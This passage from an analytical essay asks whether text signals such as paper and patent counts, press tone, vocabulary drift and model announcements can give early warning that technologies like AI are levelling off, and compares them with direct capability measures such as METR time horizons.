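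Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, offer a more ambitious defence. Models of how products spread predict new buyers from existing ones, so they have little or no predictive power before anyone has bought the product. Expectations already exist at that stage and influence what people do. Shi and Herniman cite Alkemade and Suurs, who argue that hopes for a new technology guide decisions more than its current performance does, because there are few ways to measure performance so early. Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype in all three technologies they followed.

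This is a good argument for studying expectations, but it applies too early in a technology's life to help detect saturation. Shi and Herniman place most of the hype curve before adoption begins. Incandescent lamps and airliners reached their limits decades after they had become ordinary products, when any hype cycle would have been long over. Even if the model describes the first few years perfectly, it doesn't cover that later period.

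Shi and Herniman also acknowledge that users of the model disagree on whether its vertical axis represents expectations or visibility. This matters for text mining because the two can move in opposite directions. A fatal accident makes a technology more visible but lowers expectations of it, so the number of articles would rise while their tone became more negative.

### Whose opinion the texts record

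Analysts usually measure tone with sentiment analysis, in which a program rates each text as positive or negative, using either word lists or a trained language model. The average rating can change even if nobody's opinion does, for example because journalists cite different people. In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) compared articles from leading American news organisations that cited people directly involved in developing AI products, in business or at universities, with articles that did not. The two groups differed significantly in how they framed AI.

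Suppose 80 per cent of articles quoting developers are favourable, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. If 70 per cent of all articles quote developers, 68 per cent of the coverage is favourable. If journalists then look for more independent sources, and only 30 per cent of articles quote developers, the favourable share falls to 52 per cent. On a chart, this would look like a loss of confidence, though every group held the same opinion as before. An analyst can check for this by measuring tone separately for each kind of source.

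Expert discussion seems a better place to look, since experts should notice a slowdown before reporters do. But experts don't base their long-range views only on technical results. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the debate over whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across many tasks, will transform society. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and argue that the two sides disagree more about history than about the technology. They trace much of the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead to try to predict, and what path technological development takes over the long run.

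According to Fisher and Severini, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve and flattens out, but believes that each gives way to another and that the succession produces exponential growth overall. Someone who holds this view can watch a technology saturate and remain just as optimistic, so a program that tracked the tone of Kurzweil's writing would not detect the saturation. The tone of committed sceptics would be an equally poor guide to an acceleration.

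General debate about the distant future is probably the worst case for detecting saturation. Fisher and Severini describe disputes about computing resources and the limits of scaling present systems as highly technical. Experts who argue about a specific measurement may well change their tone when the measurement changes. The analyst has to find those exchanges among a much larger volume of general opinion and show that they came before the published measurements.

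### Warnings about money and warnings about technology

Expectations affect funding, and funding affects how much work people do on a technology. Shi and Herniman summarise research by Kornelia Konrad, who found that shared expectations give companies, researchers and governments a common point of reference that helps them coordinate. Disappointing results can reverse those expectations, but so can a rival technology or a change of mood in the financial markets. Bad press might therefore come before a fall in funding for reasons unrelated to technical limits.

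The internet boom is an unusually clear case. The Nasdaq, the stock index that includes many American technology companies, peaked on 10 March 2000. Ten days later the financial weekly *Barron's* analysed 207 internet companies and warned that at least 51 would run out of cash within a year. Most of the fall in share prices came after the article. *The Economist* counts 135 large internet companies that failed in the crash.

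Press coverage of the internet economy collapsed along with investment in it. *The Industry Standard*, a magazine about internet business, sold more advertising pages in 2000 than any other magazine in America, then filed for bankruptcy in August 2001. A program that tracked the number of articles about the internet economy, or how enthusiastic they were, would have recorded a steep decline.

The technology kept improving. In commercial systems of 2000, each colour of light in an optical fibre typically carried up to 10 billion bits per second. In 2009 the telecoms company Verizon put a system into service that carried 100 billion, a tenfold gain in nine years, or about 29 per cent a year. The fibres that telecoms firms had laid during the boom became part of today's internet infrastructure. The years of bad press did not mark a technical limit, though equipment makers might have reached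 100 billion bits sooner if their customers had not stopped spending. *Barron's* was right because it had examined the companies' cash and warned about that.

Hostile coverage came before progress stopped in at least one case. From the late 1960s, campaigners and journalists in the United States criticised the cost and noise of a planned supersonic airliner. Congress stopped paying for it in March 1971, and Boeing never built the plane. A reader who took the coverage as a warning would have been right about American supersonic travel. However, the critics had identified a political obstacle, and the speed of ordinary jets had already levelled off by the time Congress voted.

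The trade press wrongly announced the end of optical lithography in the 1980s, so such warnings can be wrong, and three well-known episodes can't show how often they are right. A proper test would compare two independently compiled lists, one of technologies whose progress slowed on a known date and one of technologies whose coverage turned negative. This would give both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Studies of hype usually start from technologies that were hyped, so they leave out those that slowed without much public notice, as incandescent lamps did.

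Even if changes in tone reliably came before falls in funding, funding is only loosely linked to technological progress. *What's Behind Technological Hype?* in Issues in Science and Technology reports that American venture capital investment rose about sixfold from 2001 and that the 2018 total exceeded the peak of 2000. It argues that investment, share prices, patents and papers are all poor indicators of innovativeness, partly because people who cite them overlook the record losses of start-ups and the lack of innovation in large industries such as housing. By that argument, a rise or fall in enthusiasm and investment is poor evidence that progress has sped up or levelled off.

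## What the written record of AI captures and distorts

A text signal that worked for lamps and disk drives could still fail for AI, because the argument also depends on the fourth premise, that AI's written record behaves like those of earlier technologies. There are good reasons to doubt this premise. The companies that build the strongest AI models publish little about their methods, and language models now help write many of the papers an analyst would mine.

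### The latest counts

Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That was 6.3 per cent more than in 2023, compared with average growth of about 9 per cent a year since 2013. Patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up 8.2 per cent, compared with average growth of about 29 per cent a year since 2010. The report's first takeaway, reproduced in AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026), is that AI capability is accelerating, but an analyst who relied on these counts would conclude that AI was maturing.

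Patents on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, show a different trend. According to WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), the number of patent families published doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. WIPO attributes the surge to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Given the usual publication delay, most of the 2025 families date from between mid-2023 and mid-2024. The doubling therefore became visible in the patent record three years after ChatGPT's launch.

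Part of the rise comes from one company, the Japanese telecoms and investment group SoftBank. It filed almost all of its 2,985 generative AI patent families in 2023, and they were published in 2025. Without them, the worldwide count would have risen by about 85 per cent instead of 100. They also account for most of the increase in Japan's total, from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025.

Changes in labelling also distort the counts for individual categories. WIPO found that patents on speech, voice and music fell in 2024, while companies were launching voice products. It suggests that engineers now build voice systems on general language models, so their patents are filed under text or another heading. An analyst who followed only the speech category would have seen a decline in a field that was advancing. WIPO also thinks applicants have begun to write "large language model" instead of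 "autoregressive model", the technical term for a program that generates its output one piece at a time.

### Four definitions of an AI patent

AI patenting can appear to be speeding up or slowing down depending on which patents one counts. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applied four existing definitions to all US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. The last two columns of the table show how much the yearly number of patents grew over each decade.

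| Definition | How it selects patents | Patents found | Growth, 2000–2009 | Growth, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | The text contains terms such as "neural network" or "computer vision" | 54,145 | 39 per cent | 377 per cent |
| Science | The patent cites scientific work on AI | 178,004 | 132 per cent | 91 per cent |
| WIPO | Keywords combined with patent classification codes | 158,652 | 121 per cent | 302 per cent |
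| US patent office | A program trained to recognise AI patents from their text and citations | 595,047 | 116 per cent | 107 per cent |

The four definitions of an AI patent together covered about 732,000 patents, but only 10,062 of them, or 1.37 per cent, met all four. In 2019, AI made up 3 per cent of new US patents by the narrowest definition and 17 per cent by the broadest.

Growth accelerated in the 2010s under two of the definitions and slowed under the other two. Deep learning transformed image and speech recognition in those years, so an analyst who used the science definition would have seen AI slowing while it was advancing rapidly. The keyword definition correctly shows an acceleration, but partly because of hindsight. Hötte and colleagues took its search terms from a 2018 study, and terms that were prominent in 2018 were bound to have become more common in the years before. Someone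 drawing up the list in 2005 would probably have chosen other words.

Each of the four samples grew by an average of 12 to 15 per cent a year over the 30 years. The choice of definition therefore has little effect on the long-run trend, but it greatly affects estimates of the recent change in growth rate, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

### What the leading laboratories leave out

Most AI papers come from people who do not build the leading models. Stanford HAI attributes 68 per cent of the AI papers of 2024 to universities and 11.5 per cent to companies, excluding papers whose authors' employers are unknown. But companies alone made 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, and universities alone made one. Company papers have also become rarer among each year's 100 most-cited AI papers, falling from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

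Developers released 80 of those 95 models without the code used to train them. Several of the largest companies also stopped disclosing how many parameters their models have. Parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, are a rough measure of its size. Reported counts climbed until 2022 and have stayed near one trillion for three years. A program that collected these counts from papers and announcements would find a plateau caused by the change in disclosure. Stanford HAI notes, however, that the computing power used for training, which outsiders can estimate, kept rising.

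Patent counts are also a poor guide to who is ahead in AI. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, more than any other organisation, yet WIPO found only 35 patent filings by the company. SoftBank has about 85 times as many patent families. WIPO infers that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed, which fits the finding by Chen, Hoberg and Maksimovic that companies with many new products prefer secrecy to patents.

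Laboratories also have models they have not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, with a technical report that omitted the model's size, training data and computing power. For seven months, nearly everything in print about language models described weaker systems. If the delay between training and release stayed the same, the public record would be late but would still show the right rate of progress. If a company that used to wait three months began to wait nine, outsiders would see six extra months without progress, even though its researchers had not slowed down.

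Much of the progress in AI comes from using more computing power, which papers record poorly. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the number of papers grew by a single-digit percentage in the latest year. Bin Ramli's test, described earlier, found no sign that growth in papers predicts growth in the computing power of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's independent estimates of that power are usually based on a model's hardware or design, but when Epoch lacks those details it may infer the computing power from the model's benchmark scores. Using these estimates to explain rising scores would then be partly circular.

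### More papers from the same researchers

Paper counts are comparable across years only if writing a paper takes roughly the same effort each year, and language models have reduced that effort. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured the effect using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the word frequencies of the two versions, and used the differences to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They treated each author's first flagged paper as the date the author adopted language models, then compared the author's output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

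Authors who adopted language models went on to post 36.2 per cent more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, 52.9 per cent more on the biology server bioRxiv, and 59.8 per cent more on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, up to 89.3 per cent, probably because writing in English had taken them the most time.

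These figures may overstate what language models caused. An author can count as an adopter only by posting a paper, so someone who happens to post many papers in a busy year has more chances of being flagged. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity. They also left out papers in the core AI subjects so that the boom in AI research would not inflate the result, which means the figures do not apply directly to AI. However, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, a 2025 work covering 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, found that the use of language models grew fastest in computer science, which suggests that AI researchers are at least as affected.

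If half the authors in a field adopt language models over two years and each then writes 36 per cent more papers, the field's output rises by 18 per cent, or nearly 9 per cent a year, without any additional research. The AI literature grew more slowly than that in 2024, by 6.3 per cent, so if AI researchers responded this way, the number of papers they would have written unaided may have been falling. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that a paper count can no longer distinguish more research from easier writing.

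The link between good writing and good research has weakened as well. Kusumegi and colleagues scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to appear in a journal or at a conference if they were written without a language model, but less likely if they were written with one. They found the same reversal in the review scores of 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality because many preprints from 2023 and 2024 had not had time to complete peer review by the end of the study, but the review scores do not have that problem.

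The reversal also holds for promotional language, which affects one of the older signals. The forecasting system ARBITER counted statements that a technology was useful or better than something else, and these predicted growth only weakly even when people had to write them. They are probably worth less now that a language model may add such phrases unasked. A polished abstract has also become poor evidence of a paper's quality, whether good or bad. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), which analyses 69,209 articles on health informatics, concludes that such assistance is not simply a marker of lower quality.

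### New words without new ideas

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that 89 per cent of biomedical papers contained traces of language model use by December 2025. They used the full text of 1.19 million papers and a list of 379 words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT appeared.

Their method is easiest to follow with one word. Judging by the trend from 2018 to 2022, "these" should have appeared in 33 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50 per cent. Suppose that every abstract edited by a language model contains the word. If the edited share is β, then

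0.50 = (1 − β) × 0.33 + β × 1

which gives β = 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25 per cent. In reality some edited abstracts do not contain "these", so the true share must be higher. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with groups of words, chosen so that almost every edited text would contain at least one, and took the highest reliable result. In simulations with a known answer, the method was wrong by less than two percentage points.

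The estimate assumes that without language models people's writing would have followed the old trend, but some people may have picked up the new style by reading it. It also counts a paper if a model was used on any part of it. For abstracts alone, the share was 68 per cent.

A program that looks for emerging terms can mistake style words for new research topics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 common words through 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words surged, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then fell. "Delve", the best-known case, was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. A program that judges terms by their growth alone would classify it as a research topic that boomed and died within three years.

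Analysts can remove such words, and most of the language seems to have changed little. Bekkerman and colleagues found no clear break in vocabulary variety after 2022, and the density of scientific terms kept rising as before. They call the affected vocabulary negligible compared with the tens of millions of different words in the papers they studied. That comparison understates the change because most of those words are rare, and about 7 per cent of the common words departed from their earlier trend. With only three years of data after 2022, their tests could also have missed a moderate change.

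Measures based on meaning are harder to clean. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The students had revised their own drafts in response to an expert's comments, and the researchers asked three language models to revise the same drafts using the same comments. They then turned all the versions into vectors. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' were larger and went in the same direction, even when the instructions asked for minimal edits.

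Semantic drift is sensitive to language-model revisions that shift the wording of many texts in the same direction, because these shifts add up in a field's average instead of cancelling out. As more authors use language models, that average can therefore move even if nobody has a new idea.

The effect is probably modest for scientific abstracts. In Bin Ramli's study of AI, papers and patents on statistical machine learning drifted by only 0.012 between the periods before and after the end of 2021. Some of the later authors must have used language models, so editing by these models cannot have moved the average far. The effect is too small to explain the drift of 0.332 in the texts on language models, but it could hide a slowdown in a mature field, where the genuine drift may be no larger.

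Changes in wording can mislead even when they reflect real changes in research. Bekkerman and colleagues measured how much randomly paired papers differ in their technical terms. In computer science the difference has shrunk almost steadily since 2015, because more and more researchers work on deep learning and generative AI. The field's main technology was improving quickly during that time, so a narrowing field isn't necessarily a mature one. In biology and medicine the difference also seemed to shrink, and faster after 2022. Most of that decline came from journals standardising their formats, and it disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, many of them from licences and statements of who did what.

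### Models that researchers abandon sooner

The use of language models as research tools is the hardest case to judge from scientific papers. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them. A paper can cite a model without using it, so Trišović had another model read the sentences around each citation, and it identified 22,504 papers that used the cited model to produce their results.

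The number of papers using a typical model rises after its release, peaks and then falls, and each new generation goes through this sequence faster. Models released in 2019 reached their peak after about 4 years, those from 2021 after 2.9 years, and those from 2023 after 1.5. Trišović also measured a model's lifespan, the time during which its use stays above half its peak. With each later year of release, the time to the peak shortens by 27 per cent and the lifespan by 23 per cent.

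These curves are compatible with rapid growth, although on their own they suggest a technology in decline. The invented figures below show why. They count the papers that use each of three successive models.

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – | – | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | – | – | 70 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | – | 170 |
| 4 | 100 | 150 | – | 250 |
| 5 | 60 | 200 | 250 | 510 |
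| 6 | 30 | 90 | 450 | 570 |

Model A peaks three years after its release and model B after two, and both then lose most of their users. The total still rises every year because researchers keep switching to newer models. An analyst who searched only for model A's name would report that interest had collapsed, much as one who followed only recurrent neural networks would have missed the rise of transformers.

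Trišović considers replacement by better models a natural explanation for the shortening but does not claim to have shown it. Researchers also switch when a provider cuts its prices or withdraws an old model. Some of the shortening may also come from the data, because Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, which removes recent models that are slow to peak. However, only five of the 62 models lacked a clear peak, so this cannot explain much of the trend.

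The evidence for the newest models is thinner. A model released in 2023 has only three yearly counts, for 2023 through 2025. Trišović estimated each peak by fitting a quadratic curve, which passes exactly through any three points, so one unusual year can determine where the peak falls. The database snapshot dates from February 2026 and may have missed some papers from late 2025, which would make recent use seem to fall. When Trišović restricted the sample to models with longer records, the trend weakened only modestly, which suggests that it is real.

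Model lifespans might one day help detect saturation. If new models stopped being much better than old ones, researchers would have less reason to switch, and lifespans might lengthen. But a model's lifespan is known only after its use has fallen to half its peak, so this sign would appear years late. Models that become part of standard software may also stop being cited because everyone takes them for granted, though people still use them.

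### Announcements of AI models

The web pages and blog posts in which companies announce new models are product copy, with the same weaknesses as advertisements for processors. Version numbers are the easiest feature to extract and among the least reliable. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 two months later, so a program that sorted the models by number would put them in the wrong order. In 2024 Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June and one in October. The first solved 33.4 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and the second solved 49.0 per cent, but a program that looked for new version numbers would have recorded no change.

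Most announcements also include scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The scores depend on how the company runs the test. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised a score of 90.0 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 86.4 per cent for GPT-4. But Google had let Gemini reason through each question 32 times and usually take the most common answer, while GPT-4 had answered after seeing five examples. Google's technical report gave results for both methods:

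| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7 per cent | 86.4 per cent |
| 32 reasoned attempts | 90.0 per cent | 87.3 per cent |

Gemini led by 2.7 points when both models used the more elaborate method and trailed by 2.7 when both used the simpler one. The advertised gap of 3.6 points compared Gemini's score on the more elaborate method with the other model's score on the simpler one. An analyst who recorded only headline scores would be unable to separate better models from more generous tests.

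Companies also choose which benchmarks to report. They have good reason to drop one when models answer nearly every question correctly, because scores near 100 per cent no longer separate a good model from a better one. But they can also leave out a test on which a new model did badly. A program could look for dropped benchmarks by listing those in each announcement and checking which are missing from the next. A dropped benchmark was probably exhausted if its last published scores were close to the maximum, but the omission deserves a closer look if they were far below it.

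### Texts that are still informative

System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks, are more useful than announcements because they often include results that a company would not put in a headline, such as failures and comparisons with its own earlier models. But the developer still writes them and chooses the tests, and they usually appear on the day of release, so they give no advance warning. They can show whether the improvement from one model to the next is getting smaller if the developer repeats the same tests under the same conditions.

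Papers that introduce benchmarks are better for comparing companies. They explain where the tasks came from and how to score the answers, and many report how well people do. Anyone with access to the models can then test old and new ones under the same conditions. Text mining can collect model names, scores, test conditions and dates from these papers into a performance record, which is safer than inferring performance from vocabulary or the number of documents.

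Company reports are the most informative texts about computing power. Listed companies must disclose what they spend on buildings and equipment, and often tell investors what they plan to spend next. Data centres take a year or more to build, so a cut in planned spending could become public well before it affected the models. Such a cut could come from higher borrowing costs or weak sales as well as from saturation, and a company that keeps spending may be wrong about what the money will achieve.

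## Early warning of AI trends: the alarms so far and how to test one

Since late 2024, people have announced a slowdown in AI at least three times, based on company leaks, a disappointing product and a curve fitted to test results. AI capabilities kept rising after all three. None of these alarms came from text mining, but a text signal would be useful only if it did better.

### Leaks about larger models, November 2024

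In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported within days of each other that the leading AI companies were gaining less from making their models larger. According to The Information, OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text.

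The reports may well have been right about pre-training. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was the first of the reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in many steps before answering, and the Reuters article described this method as a way round the limit. A program that scored the tone of the coverage would have recorded bad news about AI and missed the article's explanation of where the next gains were likely to come from.

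In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that growth in time horizons sped up from doubling about every 185 days in 2024 to about every 135 days in the first eight months of 2025.

### Disappointment with GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many people expected a comparable leap. Five days later The New Yorker published an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport titled "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

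METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong, tdo (2025) compared this with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous record. One reader replied that GPT-5's results were strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which time horizons grow ever faster. Another noted that the best score on the software test SWE-bench was about 75 per cent, while the scenario predicted 85 per cent by the end of August.

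These readers had good evidence that progress was slower than one very fast forecast, but not that it was levelling off. The horizon had risen by half in the four months since o3, which is close to METR's long-run average of one doubling every seven months. ryan_greenblatt had thought a horizon of eight hours by August was possible, and concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps.

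### A curve fitted to the test results, February 2026

The third alarm used direct measurements of capability. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already been slowing for months. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too.

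The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of a little over an hour and a half. The inflection point is halfway to the ceiling, so this curve implies a ceiling of three to four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12. METR added the Opus 4.5 result seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper and the Opus 4.6 result eleven days after it, according to the log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

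| Model | When METR published its result | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last row comes from METR's newest measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase a year. METR changed its task set in January and again in November 2026, so the later rows are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. When METR (2026) announced the January change, it reported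 that the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error.

The fit went wrong partly because of how it weighted the data. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every model a similar influence. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so the few newest models dominate their fit. An error of 10 per cent on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256 to the total squared error, while predicting zero for GPT-4's 4-minute horizon adds only 16. Their logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two methods minimise different errors. Logistic fits also tend to place the inflection point close to the present. METR rejects them for time horizons because small changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

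Ge and colleagues' second model treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. They estimated that base models had passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024, about a week after the press reports, and that reasoning would do so on 6 June 2026. They also analysed a simplified version with many components. If three components each double capability every year, the total grows eightfold a year. It grows fourfold once one of them has levelled off, twofold after the second, and not at all after the third unless new components arrive.

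This model's forecast was close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then began to level off, but the measurements published in November do not show a plateau. Either reasoning could improve further than the fit allowed, or researchers found something new. Ge and colleagues say that judging whether another breakthrough is coming requires knowledge of the field.

Those forecasters at least had measurements of what they wanted to predict. An analyst working from papers or patents must first show that some feature of the texts tracks capability, and then faces the same problem of extrapolation.

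### Whether texts announced the leaps

If texts contain early signs of new components, they should have contained signs of reasoning models before 2024 and of AI's results in mathematics before 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

AI papers and patents both grew more slowly than usual in 2024, a misleading sign of saturation before reasoning models arrived. The yearly totals also became available only long after o1-preview's release.

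Vocabulary looks like a better warning sign in hindsight. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published a paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper had thousands of citations by the time OpenAI released o1-preview more than two and a half years later, so a program that looked for fast-growing terms could have found the phrase in time. But it would also have found "prompt engineering" and "instruction tuning", and a growth curve doesn't show which of several fashionable terms will lead to a large advance. A forecast would have counted as a warning only if it had singled out chain of thought in, say, 2023 and given a date and size for the expected gain.

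The most important step was also missing from the literature. According to Ge and colleagues, chain-of-thought reasoning had been popular for some time, but explicitly training models to reason began with o1, and OpenAI did that work privately. The most specific public notice was a Reuters report in July 2024, two months before o1's release, that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. A single leak would hardly have changed a count of articles.

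In mathematics, the best early evidence of AI progress came from direct tests. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems performed at silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. A year later, models from both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. These results showed that AI was improving quickly at proofs well before it began to settle famous open problems. Researchers could use old snapshots of preprint databases to check whether papers on machine-written proofs surged before those medals. The check would be informative only if it included other subfields in which papers surged but no leap followed.

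### What direct measures offer

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose solutions a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them, and takes an average of the successful times as the length of each task. A model then attempts every task about six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length in minutes)

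The log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the time horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero. If α is 7 and β is 1, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would complete about 73 per cent of 64-minute tasks and 27 per cent of 256-minute ones.

METR's tests have a large advantage in speed. Testing a model takes at least one or two weeks, whereas a patent application filed the day METR published its Opus 4.6 result would normally stay secret until August 2027. The tests also measure what the model can do, so nobody has to interpret a change in vocabulary.

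Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using item-response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare candidates who took different exams. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and models B and C both took a hard one. B's results show how much harder the second test is, so the index can put A and C on one scale. The index can therefore continue after an old benchmark becomes too easy, as long as some models have taken both the old test and the new one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain the drawback in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Unlike time horizons, which are measured in hours, points on the index have no meaning outside it.

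METR used an index of this sort to look for acceleration at a single company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR thought AI's own contribution to research had probably caused much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence.

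### Where direct measures fail

A set of tasks can no longer measure progress well once models can do nearly all of them. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is about 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest pace. A real plateau could begin within that range without anyone noticing. A benchmark can also produce a false plateau, because a model that already solves every task can't score any higher.

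METR's human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29 per cent of them are experts' estimates because too few people completed the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. This is reassuring because detecting a plateau depends more on the rate of growth than on the level. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are and could mean that the true doubling time is different. This possible bias remains untested.

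Nguyen and Fithian found a subtler problem with the scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They instead fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the standard method on all 12 measures. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that tasks longer than the present limit of about 30 hours may break the pattern again.

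An invented example shows how such a break could cause a false alarm. Suppose that on some scale of difficulty, tasks of 30 minutes score 10, tasks of 5 hours score 20 and tasks of 50 hours score 40. A model series that gains 10 points every year goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours in one year, and then takes two years to reach 50 hours. The chart of time horizons would show growth slowing sharply even though ability rose at a constant rate. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that statements such as "AI is hitting the wall" make sense only on a scale where each step represents an equal improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer, and that no measure of AI capability has such a scale.

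METR's main tasks also leave out work whose quality a computer can't judge. In November 2026, METR added tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

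In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports a much larger gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. Naam used Epoch's index to estimate METR horizons for recent models, and compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The estimated horizon for the leading models in September 2026, at an 80 per cent success rate, was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

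This deserves attention as a possible fourth alarm. Some of the gap could come from employees giving AI tasks that are impossible or poorly specified, an objection Naam discusses. A constant gap wouldn't matter to a forecaster, since both measures would slow together. A widening gap would mean AI could level off in everyday use while its benchmark results kept climbing. Four months of data from one company can't show whether the gap is constant or widening.

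### Combining texts with benchmarks

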